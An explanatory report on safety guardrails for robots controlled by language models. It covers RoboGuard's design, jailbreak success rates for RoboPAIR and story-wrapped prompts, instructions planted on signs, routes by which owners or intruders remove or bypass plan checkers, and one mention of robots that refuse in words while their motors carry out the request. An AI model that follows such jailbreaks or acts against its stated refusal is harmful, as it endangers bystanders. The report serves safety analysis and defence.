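# Owner removal of safety guardrails on robots that run open models locally

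## What does a plan checker protect against, and who must control it?

A language-model robot uses a large language model to choose actions that will carry out instructions given in ordinary words. Since about 2022, researchers have connected such models to wheeled robots, robot arms and drones, and companies now sell some of these machines for homes, warehouses and offices. Some of the models run only on their developers' servers, where a robot's owner can use them but cannot change them. Others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run on their own computer.

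Language models make mistakes, and people can talk them into doing things that their developers trained them to refuse. Researchers have therefore built plan checkers, which are programs separate from the model that inspect each proposed plan and block or replace the unsafe ones. When a robot runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the plan checker is also a program on the owner's machine. The owner can delete it, switch it off or rewrite its rules, all of which count here as removal. So the protection depends both on how well the checker judges plans and on who can remove it.

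### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a household robot to carry a pan of hot oil from the stove to the dining table, and the shortest route goes through a living room where a child is playing on the floor.

Perception software uses data from cameras and other sensors to build a world model, which is a record of the objects, places and people around the robot. The instruction and the world model go to the planner, a language model that turns the request into a sequence of actions chosen from a menu of skills programmers wrote in advance. Here the sequence might be to pick up the pan, go to the living room, go to the dining room and put down the pan. Other software converts each action into wheel speeds and joint angles, and firmware, the low-level software on the robot's chips, drives the motors. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) count four layers (user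 interface, planner, action translator, low-level controller) and point out that security can fail at every boundary between them.

The pan plan is dangerous because it carries hot oil close to a child, even though the robot moves slowly, touches nobody and stays within its force limits. This is a contextual hazard, meaning that the danger depends on the setting in which the robot acts. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "action safety" for the older concern with collisions, joint limits and contact forces, and "decision safety" for the newer concern with contextual hazards. A filter that measures only speed and distance cannot distinguish hot oil from cold water, and plan checkers exist to catch the hazards it misses.

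However, the best-developed checkers need a planner that writes out its steps. Some robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model of this type, generates robot actions without first listing named steps. A safety program for such a robot has to work from the movement commands or from the model's internal signals. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of these robots, describes one system that uses the internal signals and finds few others like it at the level of the model.

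### How RoboGuard works

RoboGuard is one such checker. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University built it and described it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which a robotics journal accepted in 2026.

Before the robot moves, a system designer writes safety rules in plain English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The designer also supplies a list of the functions the robot can execute, such as `goto(destination)`.

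Once the robot is running, a second language model applies those rules to the surroundings. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model, after the hardware security term for a component whose correctness the rest of the system depends on. It receives the rules, the list of functions and the current world model, a graph whose nodes are places and objects and whose links show which places connect and which objects the robot can reach from where. It never receives the user's instruction, so a manipulative prompt cannot reach it directly. The model goes through the rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning and produces constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

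The notation is compact. `G` means "always", `F` "eventually", `U` "until" and `!` "not". The constraint `G(!goto(region_1))` forbids the robot ever to enter region 1. For the pan of oil, a suitable constraint could look like this (the example is an illustration; the robot in the experiments drove around and inspected things, and carried no pans):

`G(pick_up(pan) -> (!goto(living_room) U put_down(pan)))`

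Under this constraint, after picking up the pan, the robot stays out of the living room until it has put the pan down. RoboGuard joins all such constraints into a single formula, φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾, which holds only if every one of them holds.

The last stage uses no language model. RoboGuard converts φ_safe into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, some of them marked as accepting. It then feeds in the planner's actions one by one. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead unchanged; otherwise, RoboGuard returns the safety specification instead of the plan. The route through the living room fails at its second action, but a route through the hallway passes if the robot puts the pan down at the end.

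Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last stage always yields a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed. The theorem does not show that the formula captures the danger. If the root-of-trust model fails to connect hot oil with a child on the floor, the automaton will pass the plan. The failures in the experiments were of this sort. Some trials, for instance, required the guard to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

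The world model is the other weak point. When the researchers told a real robot to find and collide with a person, the world model contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore without constraint. It added a constraint once the robot had detected someone. A child hidden behind a sofa would also be missing from the formula.

### What the tests measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what it was trained to refuse, without changing the software. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, as the worst case. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, searching for a weapon and driving into a person. They ran the 70 prompts in three kinds of simulated setting (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for 210 trials per attack. The planner and the root-of-trust model both ran on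 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The strongest attacks came from RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies.

| How the harmful request reached the robot | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request wrapped in a fixed fictional story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
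| RoboPAIR, told the guard's verdicts | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the world model | not applicable | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the guard's constraints | not applicable | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, given the full state of guard and world model | not applicable | 5.2% |

The harmless tasks all still succeeded with RoboGuard in place. On a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, 35 harmful prompts succeeded every time under RoboPAIR without the guard and never with it. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because, the researchers explain, they could build harder scenes in simulation than in the real world.

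The result also depends on a capable root-of-trust model. In the office-building scenes, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of trials against the full system. That rose to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the root-of-trust model from reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. An owner who runs everything locally needs a root-of-trust model that fits on the robot's own computer, and a weaker one would probably miss more hazards. The researchers also tested only one family of attack, with fifteen queries per attempt and GPT-4o as the attacking model, so a stronger attacker might well succeed more than 5.2% of the time.

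The last row of the table matters most for the question of control. The attacker in that row is given the constraints, the reasoning behind them, a step-by-step verdict on its own failed plans and the map the guard relies on. But it can use these only to write another prompt. It cannot edit the rules, alter the constraints or stop the program.

Other plan checkers share this arrangement. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists one that runs a second safety model in parallel with the planner, isolated from the planner's context. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes another that, in a test on a real robot, halted an arm that had picked up a knife and was about to swing it around. Each works only if the checker is still running when the planner produces a dangerous plan.

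### Jailbreak and removal

In the robot jailbreaks that Gong and colleagues review, the attacker needs an executable action, so a forbidden sentence alone is of no use. They also report that a robot can refuse in words while its motors carry out the request. A jailbreak leaves the safety software in place, so the attacker has to succeed again each time, against a guard that its maker can improve. Each attempt against RoboGuard also takes a fairly large amount of computation. RoboGuard uses a single query of about 4,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for one check, while the adaptive attacks used between 20,000 and 53,000.

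Once an owner removes the guard, it stays off and nobody has to outwit it. The success rates in the table's right-hand column no longer apply, and those in the column to its left do. The only protection left is the planner's own training, which helped in the experiments, where GPT-4o refused nearly all the plain harmful requests by itself. But the owner of an open-weight model can alter the model too. The training would also do little in the hot oil case, because taking a pan to a table is an ordinary request that the planner has no reason to refuse.

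RoboGuard's rules are meant to be changed, which its designers count among its main strengths. They tested this in two further scenarios. For a disaster-response robot, they replaced the privacy rule with one against obstructing first responders. For a construction-site robot, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas because the robot has to enter them. The guard worked about as well with the new rules, letting through one unsafe behaviour across both scenarios. RoboGuard enforces whatever rules it is given, so whoever can edit them is in effect the system designer. In a laboratory that is a researcher, but in a home it is usually the owner, who is also the deployer, the person who sets the robot up and runs it. An owner annoyed that the robot keeps taking the long way round with the pan can delete the rule that causes it.

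### Four kinds of adversary

In computer security, an adversary is anyone whose actions a protection has to withstand, whether or not they mean harm. It helps to rank a robot's adversaries by how much of the machine they control. Each level breaks an assumption that held at the level below.

**A person giving prompts** can be the owner, a visitor or a child. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes users ranging from the negligent, who try a mildly unsafe request to see what happens, to the determined, who probe for loopholes. A printed notice in view of the camera can have the same effect as a spoken prompt. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot that reads a sign redirecting all deliveries to another nurses' station. In their tests, two planners followed planted instructions of this type in 109 of 240 trials, and a separate authorisation program then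 rejected all 109 resulting actions. The assumption that the planner will refuse bad instructions fails on this rung. Plan checkers are designed for that failure, and there is good evidence that they help here.

**A remote intruder.** *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot-dog security, assumes an adversary who cannot touch the robot but can reach it through wireless links, cloud services and radio interference. Gong and colleagues cite work that found robots on the open internet whose messaging software accepted control messages without verifying the sender. These commands bypass the planner, so a checker attached to the planner never inspects them. An intruder who falsifies sensor data can also erase a child from the robot's world model. The checker depends on every command passing through it and on an accurate world model, and a remote intruder can undermine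 both. The owner, though, still wants the checker to work and has good reason to install updates and set passwords.

**An owner with administrator access** can change any program or file on the robot's main computer, and so can stop the checker or rewrite its rules. This breaks the assumption that the checker is running as its designer intended. Research on robot security mostly excludes attackers with this access. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) define six classes of adversary for language-model robots, and assume that none of them can run privileged code at the start of the attack. They place threats that need such access outside their scope. That is sensible for a study of outsiders, but an owner has this access from the first day. Cryptography alone does not stop the owner. The authorisation program of Chepuri and Srivastava accepts only missions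 signed with the operator's secret key, and in a home the owner would normally hold that key.

**An owner with tools and spare parts** can open the casing and replace components, including the computer itself. Even a check in firmware or a protected chip therefore lasts only as long as the robot still contains that part and depends on it. Nagaraja and colleagues include a tamperer with sustained physical access, but only one who inserts a device between a sensor and the computer to change what the robot perceives.

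The higher rungs require more skill and money, and someone on the fourth can do everything someone on the third can. A robot maker can therefore benefit from making owners climb higher, even if that doesn't stop the most determined ones.

### The reference-monitor test

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of protection for more than fifty years. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account might modify the operating system "to by-pass or suspend security controls". It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson wrote that the monitor must be tamper-proof,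 always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

The panel judged that real products did not meet these requirements. On one commercial system of the day, memory checks lapsed whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf, so the monitor was not always invoked. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify.

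RoboGuard does moderately well on the same test, as long as the adversary only writes prompts. It sits in the robot's control loop and checks every plan from the planner, but not commands that reach the motors by another route. Prompts cannot tamper with it. Its final stage, the automaton, is a short algorithm with a proof. The root-of-trust model fails the size requirement because nobody can exhaustively test a large language model, and the observed errors arose there. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which applies Anderson's requirements to AI agents on ordinary computers, argues that the monitor has to sit outside the model because a rule in the model's prompt arrives together with the untrusted data it should govern. Using a second model as the monitor is only a partial solution, because it still receives text that the agent controls.

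Once the adversary has administrator access, RoboGuard fails the test because the checker is no longer tamper-proof and nothing forces the robot to invoke it. According to Anderson's report, the reference monitor presupposes positive identification of every user and adequate physical security for the machine, which its principles do not cover. The Air Force could supply both because it owned the computers and controlled the buildings, and the malicious user was someone else. With a household robot, the user whom the monitor might need to restrain also administers the computer and controls physical access to it.

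### Non-bypassable for whom?

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues at Texas A&M, Purdue, Amazon and NVIDIA applied the old requirement to robots. They define a modular safety guardrail as a "non-bypassable, execution-time safety architecture" that sits between the robot's models and its physical execution layer, and through which all proposals for perception, planning and control must pass. The guardrail has a decision gate, which screens plans for what they mean, and an action gate, which adjusts motor commands to keep them within physical limits.

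Kim and colleagues give an example similar to the pan of oil, in which a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A crude rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and freeze the robot in mid-motion, still holding the pan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly points out that stopping an arm that is holding a cup is itself a physical event, which can upset the assumptions behind whatever comes next. Kim and colleagues propose that the monitoring software turn the hazard into a distance that the action gate can enforce. Because the pan is hot, the robot keeps 1.0 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres that collision avoidance alone would require. It also slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away.

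Those two distances show what partial removal could look like. Suppose the action gate sits in firmware, the part that recognises hot oil runs on the main computer, and the owner deletes the hot-oil part. The robot would still avoid bumping into the child, so it would seem careful to anyone watching, but it would keep only 0.3 metres away while carrying the oil.

Kim and colleagues argue for a guardrail that the robot's own models cannot bypass. They want it to share no parameters or training objectives with the models it monitors, so that an error in the planner does not carry over into the check. The attacks they discuss work through prompts and perception, and they do not discuss an owner who wants to remove the guardrail. They also require that the guardrail be open to updates as safety needs change, which makes removal by an owner harder to prevent. Someone must have permission to replace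 the guardrail, and that permission usually also lets them install one that checks nothing.

This gap is common in the field. Gong and colleagues found that protections for the robot and its supporting services often assume trusted monitors and authenticated components, which real deployments may not provide. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk actions by AI systems, states explicitly that protection of the verifier, exclusive control of the relevant capability and the absence of other routes to execution all "remain deployment assumptions". The deployer must make them true. According to *Physical AI*, guards placed between the planner and the robot likewise restrict unsafe plans only while the safety rules, the representation of the scene and the enforcement all stay trustworthy. On a robot that runs an open model locally, all three are files and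 programs on the owner's computer.

A plan checker is worth having even when the owner controls it. It can catch the planner's mistakes, which are the most likely reason a robot would carry a pan of oil over a child in a home where everyone means well. It can also resist a guest's prank or a planted sign. The owner is the right person to control the checker in these cases, because the owner wants it to work. But protecting the child from the owner's own orders requires someone other than the owner to decide whether the rule stays in force, and by default no one else has that power over a robot that runs an open model on its own computer.

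## Which robots can owners already run with their own models?

An owner can run an open model, and so delete the plan checker around it, only on a robot that accepts the owner's own software. In late 2026, private buyers can choose from several such robots priced under $500, but these are small and weak. Stronger robots, mostly robot dogs and humanoids, are also on sale, but their makers tend either to charge far more for the ability to run the owner's software or not to offer it.

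### Arms and desktop robots

The cheapest option is a robot arm. Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open-weight models, publishes LeRobot, a free software library for recording demonstrations and training robots on them. The company also helped design the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose price started at about $100 in 2025. The owner assembles the arm, connects it to a computer and chooses what software the computer runs. Programmers gave LeRobot over 12,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) in its first year, Hugging Face (2025) reported when it bought the French robot maker Pollen Robotics. Stars show interest, but many of those programmers may not own a robot.

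Pollen's main product for private buyers is Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a moving head, a camera and no limbs. Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini* store page lists a Lite version at $399, which the owner's computer controls through a cable, and a Wireless version at $499 with a Raspberry Pi inside. About 10,000 Reachy Minis were with customers or on their way by May 2026, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026).

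Some people already run Reachy Mini with models they chose themselves. Papp (2026), in *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI*, points readers to a guide for holding conversations with the robot without an outside server. A November 2026 project in Pollen Robotics' gallery, *Reachy Mini in the wild*, combines three models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B for images and text, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model from LiquidAI, and a speech recogniser from OpenAI.

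Changing what a robot does used to take some skill. In February, after Nvidia's chief executive had shown Reachy Mini on stage reading a to-do list and sending emails, Geerling tested the robot and found the demonstration harder to reproduce than the audience had been told (*Testing Reachy Mini*, 2026). In May, Hugging Face released a toolkit in which the owner describes a behaviour in plain English and an AI agent writes the code, tests it and installs it on the robot. This takes under an hour, according to The Robot Report's *Hugging Face launches agentic toolkit for Reachy Mini* (2026). The figure is Hugging Face's own and applies to apps, not safety functions. If it is roughly right, an owner with administrator access can now change what a robot does without knowing how to program.

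Pollen's newest robot, Microduck, costs $399 and walks on two legs. It is 25 centimetres tall, weighs under 800 grams and can lift little more than 100 grams with its beak. Pollen has published all of the software but not the hardware design, and aims to deliver the first units before Christmas (Popa, 2026, *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the best-selling robots have sold around 20,000 units and that 50,000 Microducks "would be a great success" (Fried, 2026, *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*).

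Neither robot could do much bodily harm. Privacy is a more realistic concern, since both put a camera and a microphone in the home. Hugging Face says on its *Reachy Mini* page that the camera and microphone are "fully under the user's control". This protects the user's privacy, but not that of a guest or lodger whom the user wants to record.

### Robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, dominates the cheaper end of the market for larger robots. It sold 33,294 robot dogs and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its Go2 dog started at $1,600 when the repair company iFixit took one apart for *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* Spot, a better-known robot dog from the American firm Boston Dynamics, started at $75,000.

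Humanoid robots have quickly become cheap. Unitree's 1.2-metre-tall R1 started at $5,900 in July 2025 (CNX Software, *$5,900 Unitree R1 is an ultra-lightweight, customizable humanoid robot*, 2025), and Unitree now lists it in stock at $4,900. In April 2026 it released another humanoid, starting at $3,930 (CnTechPost, *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930*, 2026).

But the standard R1 does not come with the right to program it. Unitree's shop advertises "fully open joint & sensor interfaces", while a note on the same page warns that only the EDU (educational) version supports "secondary development", the company's term for running your own programs. An earlier listing by Unitree, at $4,500, was blunter and ruled it out for the standard model. The company told The Robot Report that autonomy on the R1 "is achievable but requires secondary development". Without that, the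 buyer has a remote-controlled humanoid that can also hold a conversation. (Some owners have unlocked restricted Unitree models all the same.)

The EDU version of the Unitree R1 adds a second computer, according to the retailer RobotShop. Another retailer's page, RoboStore's *Unitree R1 EDU Humanoid Robot*, lists it as an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX. For the larger G1, developer access can cost more than the robot itself. The standard G1 started at about $16,000 in mid-2025, and an MIT page records a $60,000 quote for a G1 EDU bought that December. Part of the difference paid for dexterous hands and other extras, so access alone cost less than that.

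Research and education account for 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. A university laboratory, unlike a home, usually has someone other than the programmer who is responsible for safety. But institutions' share of revenue may fall as prices do, and the market is growing fast. Unitree's Chinese rival AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That was 43.1% of the world total, which implies that all makers together shipped roughly 22,500. None of these sales figures separates robots that accept the owner's software from those that don't, so the number of humanoids running their owners' models is unknown.

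1X's NEO is the humanoid aimed most directly at homes. The announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), priced it at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. NEO runs 1X's own AI model and gains abilities through the company's software updates, and a 1X employee can guide it through unfamiliar chores. The announcement describes no way to install a different model. 1X planned to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that the first units off the line went to internal testing.

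Few homes yet have a robot that could both carry the pan of hot oil and run its owner's model. The machines that could do both are mainly EDU humanoids with optional hands and research robots such as Pollen's Reachy 2, which cost $70,000 in 2025. Reachy Mini has no arms, Microduck could not lift the pan, and the R1 as first announced had no working hands. NEO has hands with 22 degrees of freedom and can carry 25 kilograms, but 1X supplies its planner.

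### The models and the computers they need

Owners of these machines can use a general language model, such as one of the Qwen family, as the planner, or install a vision-language-action model. One such model, OpenVLA, was released in 2024 by a team led by Stanford researchers. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence released openpi, a collection that includes its π0 and π0.5 models. The same year, Nvidia released the first of its GR00T models for humanoids, and Hugging Face released SmolVLA, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

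What fits on a given robot depends first on memory. A model's weights need roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter, which is commonly two:

- OpenVLA: 7 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 14 gigabytes
- π0: 3.3 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 6.6 gigabytes
- SmolVLA: 0.45 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 0.9 gigabytes

Microduck has 1 gigabyte of memory, so even SmolVLA would leave almost nothing for the rest of the robot's software. The robot runs a much smaller movement model, which picks the next action 50 times a second. A Jetson Orin NX comes with 8 or 16 gigabytes and could hold π0, or OpenVLA in compressed form. Speed is also a limit. The OpenVLA team measured about six actions per second on a high-end gaming graphics card, and a robot's onboard computer is slower.

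Owners can also use models that a robot's onboard computer can't run. Reachy Mini Lite has no onboard computer and relies on whichever one the owner plugs in. Any robot that takes commands over a home network can use a model running on the owner's desktop computer. The owner has as much control over that model as over one running on board, because the owner administers both computers.

A closed model can also run on the robot itself. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that works without a network connection, and at launch offered it only to selected testers. They could adapt it with 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task, but did not receive weights they could publish or alter freely. The model did not come with a complete plan checker either, and Google DeepMind advised testers to connect it to separate safety-critical controllers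 and add a check on the meaning of requests. Closed weights protect any safety training inside the model but not the software around it, so a developer who added this check could later delete it as easily as one used with an open model.

### Who can change each layer

Gong and colleagues divide a robot's software into modules, including planning, a policy that turns the plan into actions, motion control, and execution by the motors. A language model normally handles only planning, but a vision-language-action model handles both planning and the policy, so an owner who installs a new one replaces both modules.

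The table divides five robots on sale in a similar way. The firmware column is the least certain. It gives the likely supplier, inferred from how each company sells its robot, because some suppliers may let owners rewrite the firmware.

| Robot | Planner | Plan checker | Movement software | Motor firmware | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachy Mini Lite | Owner | None advertised; owner can add or delete one | Owner | Pollen or its motor supplier | None listed; anyone can pull the plug |
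| Microduck | Owner | None advertised; owner can add or delete one | Owner | Pollen or its motor supplier | None listed; the battery comes out |
| Unitree R1, standard | Unitree | None advertised | Unitree | Unitree | None listed |
| Unitree R1 EDU | Owner, on the second computer | None advertised; owner can add or delete one | Owner can send joint commands | Unitree | None listed |
| 1X NEO | 1X | 1X, if there is one | 1X | 1X | None listed |

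Developer access gives the owner control of the planner, the checker and much of the movement software. Unitree could sell an R1 that lets the owner replace the planner but not alter or remove the checker, but neither its listings nor Pollen's describe such an arrangement.

The smallest robots compare best in the last column because they are the easiest for a bystander to stop. A bystander can unplug a Reachy Mini whatever software it is running, but reaching for the battery of a moving 29-kilogram humanoid is not a safe way to stop it.

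An owner with tools can go further than the table suggests. iFixit found that the Go2 has a single main board, with each motor attached separately. This layout makes repairs easier, and would make it easier to replace a board that had a safety check. Spare parts were harder to get because Unitree's website had a contact form instead of the ordering page iFixit had hoped for.

### What the licences require

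The OpenVLA, openpi, SmolVLA and GR00T releases all included model weights and code for training and running them. None included a plan checker, so the licences had no such checker to protect.

The most common licences would not stop an owner from removing a safety program. SmolVLA and openpi's code use the Apache 2.0 licence, and OpenVLA's code uses the MIT licence. Both let anyone modify the software for any purpose, and both disclaim liability for the results. Apache 2.0 requires people to mark the files they have changed only if they pass the software on. An owner who deletes a safety program and keeps the modified software at home has no duty under either licence to tell anyone.

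Some licences impose further conditions. OpenVLA's weights derive from Meta's language model Llama 2, whose use policy prohibits activities that risk death or bodily harm, including operating heavy machinery. That policy limits what the owner may do with the robot but does not require any particular safeguard. Nvidia's Open Model License comes closer to requiring one. In 2025 it covered Cosmos Reason, Nvidia's model for robot planning, and ended the user's rights if the user disabled a safety guardrail contained in the model. Later wording allows users to disable a guardrail if they replace it with a similar one suited to the purpose. The clause covers guardrails that Nvidia supplied, so it would not apply to a checker such as RoboGuard that someone had installed alongside the model. Users who breach the clause lose permission to use the model, but Nvidia would have trouble discovering a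 breach on a robot that never goes online.

Hardware terms vary just as widely. Hugging Face offers Reachy Mini "as-is, without warranties or guarantees". Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) warns customers that safe use depends on following the documentation and that the robot is not meant for the home. A customer who leases Spot does not own it, so Boston Dynamics has a claim on the robot as well as the software. 1X's monthly subscription might give it a similar claim on NEO. The buyer of a $4,900 R1 or a $399 Reachy Mini, however, can keep the robot whatever software it runs.

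## How often do owners remove safety functions, and why?

No published study seems to have measured how often owners remove safety functions from home robots. The closest survey of robot users, from 2020, appears in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025). It covered whether members of an industrial robotics community had taken steps to secure their robots, but not whether they had switched any protection off. Between 23 and 55 people answered each question.

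There are also few removals to count so far, because the makers of the programmable robots described above don't advertise plan checkers. Any estimate has to come from other machines whose owners can remove a safety function. On those machines, the rate of permanent removal is usually around 10%, and temporary removal is often more common.

### Unlocked robot dogs

The clearest case involving robots is Unitree's Go1, a robot dog older than the Go2. Unitree sold it in four versions and said that only the most expensive, the EDU, would accept commands from the owner's programs. One programmer was annoyed that the official software kit came only in compiled form, which users can't easily read or change, and started writing a replacement. The replacement, *free dog sdk*, worked on all four versions and gave owners control down to the individual leg joints. Hackaday, a news site for hardware hobbyists,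 welcomed it as a way to open up expensive features. A reader commented there that people had since unlocked the Go2 in the same way.

The developers say an early version included none of the original kit's safety features. Some of that loss comes with direct joint control. The *GO1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, warns that controlling the joints directly disables the built-in balancing safeguards.

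The programmer's stated aim was to escape Unitree's restrictions, and the project invited others to add the missing safety limits, so the safety features were lost as a side effect. An owner who installed the software to make the robot dog do push-ups might not see this as removing a safety function, and a survey about removal could miss that owner. Nobody has published how many owners installed it.

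### Guards on factory machines

A factory guard protects people partly by getting in the way of the work. A robot's plan checker does the same when it makes the robot carry a pan of hot oil the long way, through the hallway. Germany's workplace accident insurers have surveyed how often people bypass factory guards. The first results appeared in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006).

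In a survey of 940 people, about 65% of them inspectors or safety specialists, the average estimate was that just under 37% of protective devices on machines had been defeated. This figure comes from the full report, which the insurers' national association DGUV keeps online. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides it into 14% permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. The researchers relied on estimates because the metal industry's insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies, too many to inspect.

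Inspectors also recorded 202 cases in detail, with help from the machines' operators where possible. Some guards blocked the operator's view of the work, and some machines had modes that nobody could use without defeating a guard. Operators rated the resulting danger lower than the inspectors did. In the larger survey, 43% of the reasons people gave in their own words were about saving time, time pressure or raising output.

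A second survey ran from 2020 to 2022, with 839 respondents, again mostly safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that respondents estimated, on average, that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This figure is not directly comparable with the first survey's 37%, which was a share of devices in metalworking, not of machines in all sectors. In wood and metalworking companies, the second survey's figure was 39.6%. Most respondents (57.3%) thought the problem had shrunk over the previous decade.

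People defeat some safeguards far more often than others. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, while 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers. DGUV's explanation is that these devices are less of a hindrance. Owners might likewise leave a plan checker in place longer if it rarely interrupts anyone.

Respondents estimated that guards were defeated on 33% of machines where superiors tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. In a household, whoever removes a safety function is often the one who would have to object to it. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated guards.

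### Diesel pickups and e-bikes

The factory figures are informed opinions, but for diesel pickup trucks in the United States there are sales records. Some owners break federal law by removing the filters, catalysts and engine software that reduce these trucks' pollution. The usual method includes software that also keeps the "check engine" light off.

*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates how many diesel pickups had their emissions controls removed, using records from the US Environmental Protection Agency's investigations of companies that sold software for this purpose. Sellers normally restricted each copy to one truck, so the agency counted each sale as one truck with its controls removed. It confirmed 352,109 such trucks between 2009 and 2019. For some products it had records only from distributors, so it assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales and scaled the numbers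 up, which raised the total to 557,478. The two totals equal 9% and 15% of heavier diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later.

EPA warned that this figure was not an estimate of how common tampering is. It left out partial changes, other types of vehicle and 12 product lines for which EPA had no sales data. Asked how widespread the problem was, an analyst in EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* (2023) answered, "No one really knows," and cited an agency employee's estimate that the rate could reach 40% of all diesel trucks once those omissions were included. A fairly small group of owners can do most of the damage, since even the 15% produced about 75% of the emissions from all diesel trucks.

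Most e-bikes sold in Europe stop assisting the rider at 25 kilometres per hour, and some riders modify them to go faster. *Users of modified pedelecs* (Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues, 2026) found that 10% of Czech riders surveyed had modified bikes, based on 1,006 interviews completed online and in the field. The true figure may be higher, because riders were being asked to admit to something illegal.

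These riders were younger and more often male, and they rode further than other e-cyclists. They also wore helmets less often, and drank and crashed more often. The extra distance may explain some of the crashes, but the pattern suggests people who remove a limit tend to take more risks anyway. The accident rate among robots without a checker could therefore be higher than tests with ordinary users would predict.

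The e-bike industry had already tried to prevent this. According to ZIV, the German bicycle industry's association, its members promised in 2016 to make tampering harder, and a 2017 standard added requirements to detect and prevent it. We can't tell from the Czech survey how many riders would have modified their bikes without these measures.

### A rough estimate for home robots

| Machines | Basis of the figure | Permanent removal | Temporary removal |
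|---|---|---|---|
| German metalworking, 2004 | Estimates by 940 people, share of devices | 14% | 23% |
| German industry, 2020–2022 | Estimates by 839 people, share of machines | 10% | 17.2% |
| US heavier diesel pickups, 2009–2019 | Sales records, share of trucks | 9% confirmed, 15% with extrapolation | Not counted |
| Czech e-bikes, published 2026 | Riders' own answers | 10% modified | Not separated |

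The studies agree on a figure around 10% partly by luck, because they count different things. They are also all biased toward safety functions that owners tamper with, because insurers and regulators study tampering where they already have a problem, and nobody surveys the functions that everyone leaves alone. EPA, for example, chose these pickups because tampering seemed especially common among them.

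A reasonable first guess is that 10% of owners would permanently remove a plan checker that was easy to remove and sometimes annoying, but the share could easily be 3% or 30%. Many current buyers of programmable robots are researchers and hobbyists who bought them to change the software, so current buyers would probably remove the checker much more often than later, less technical buyers.

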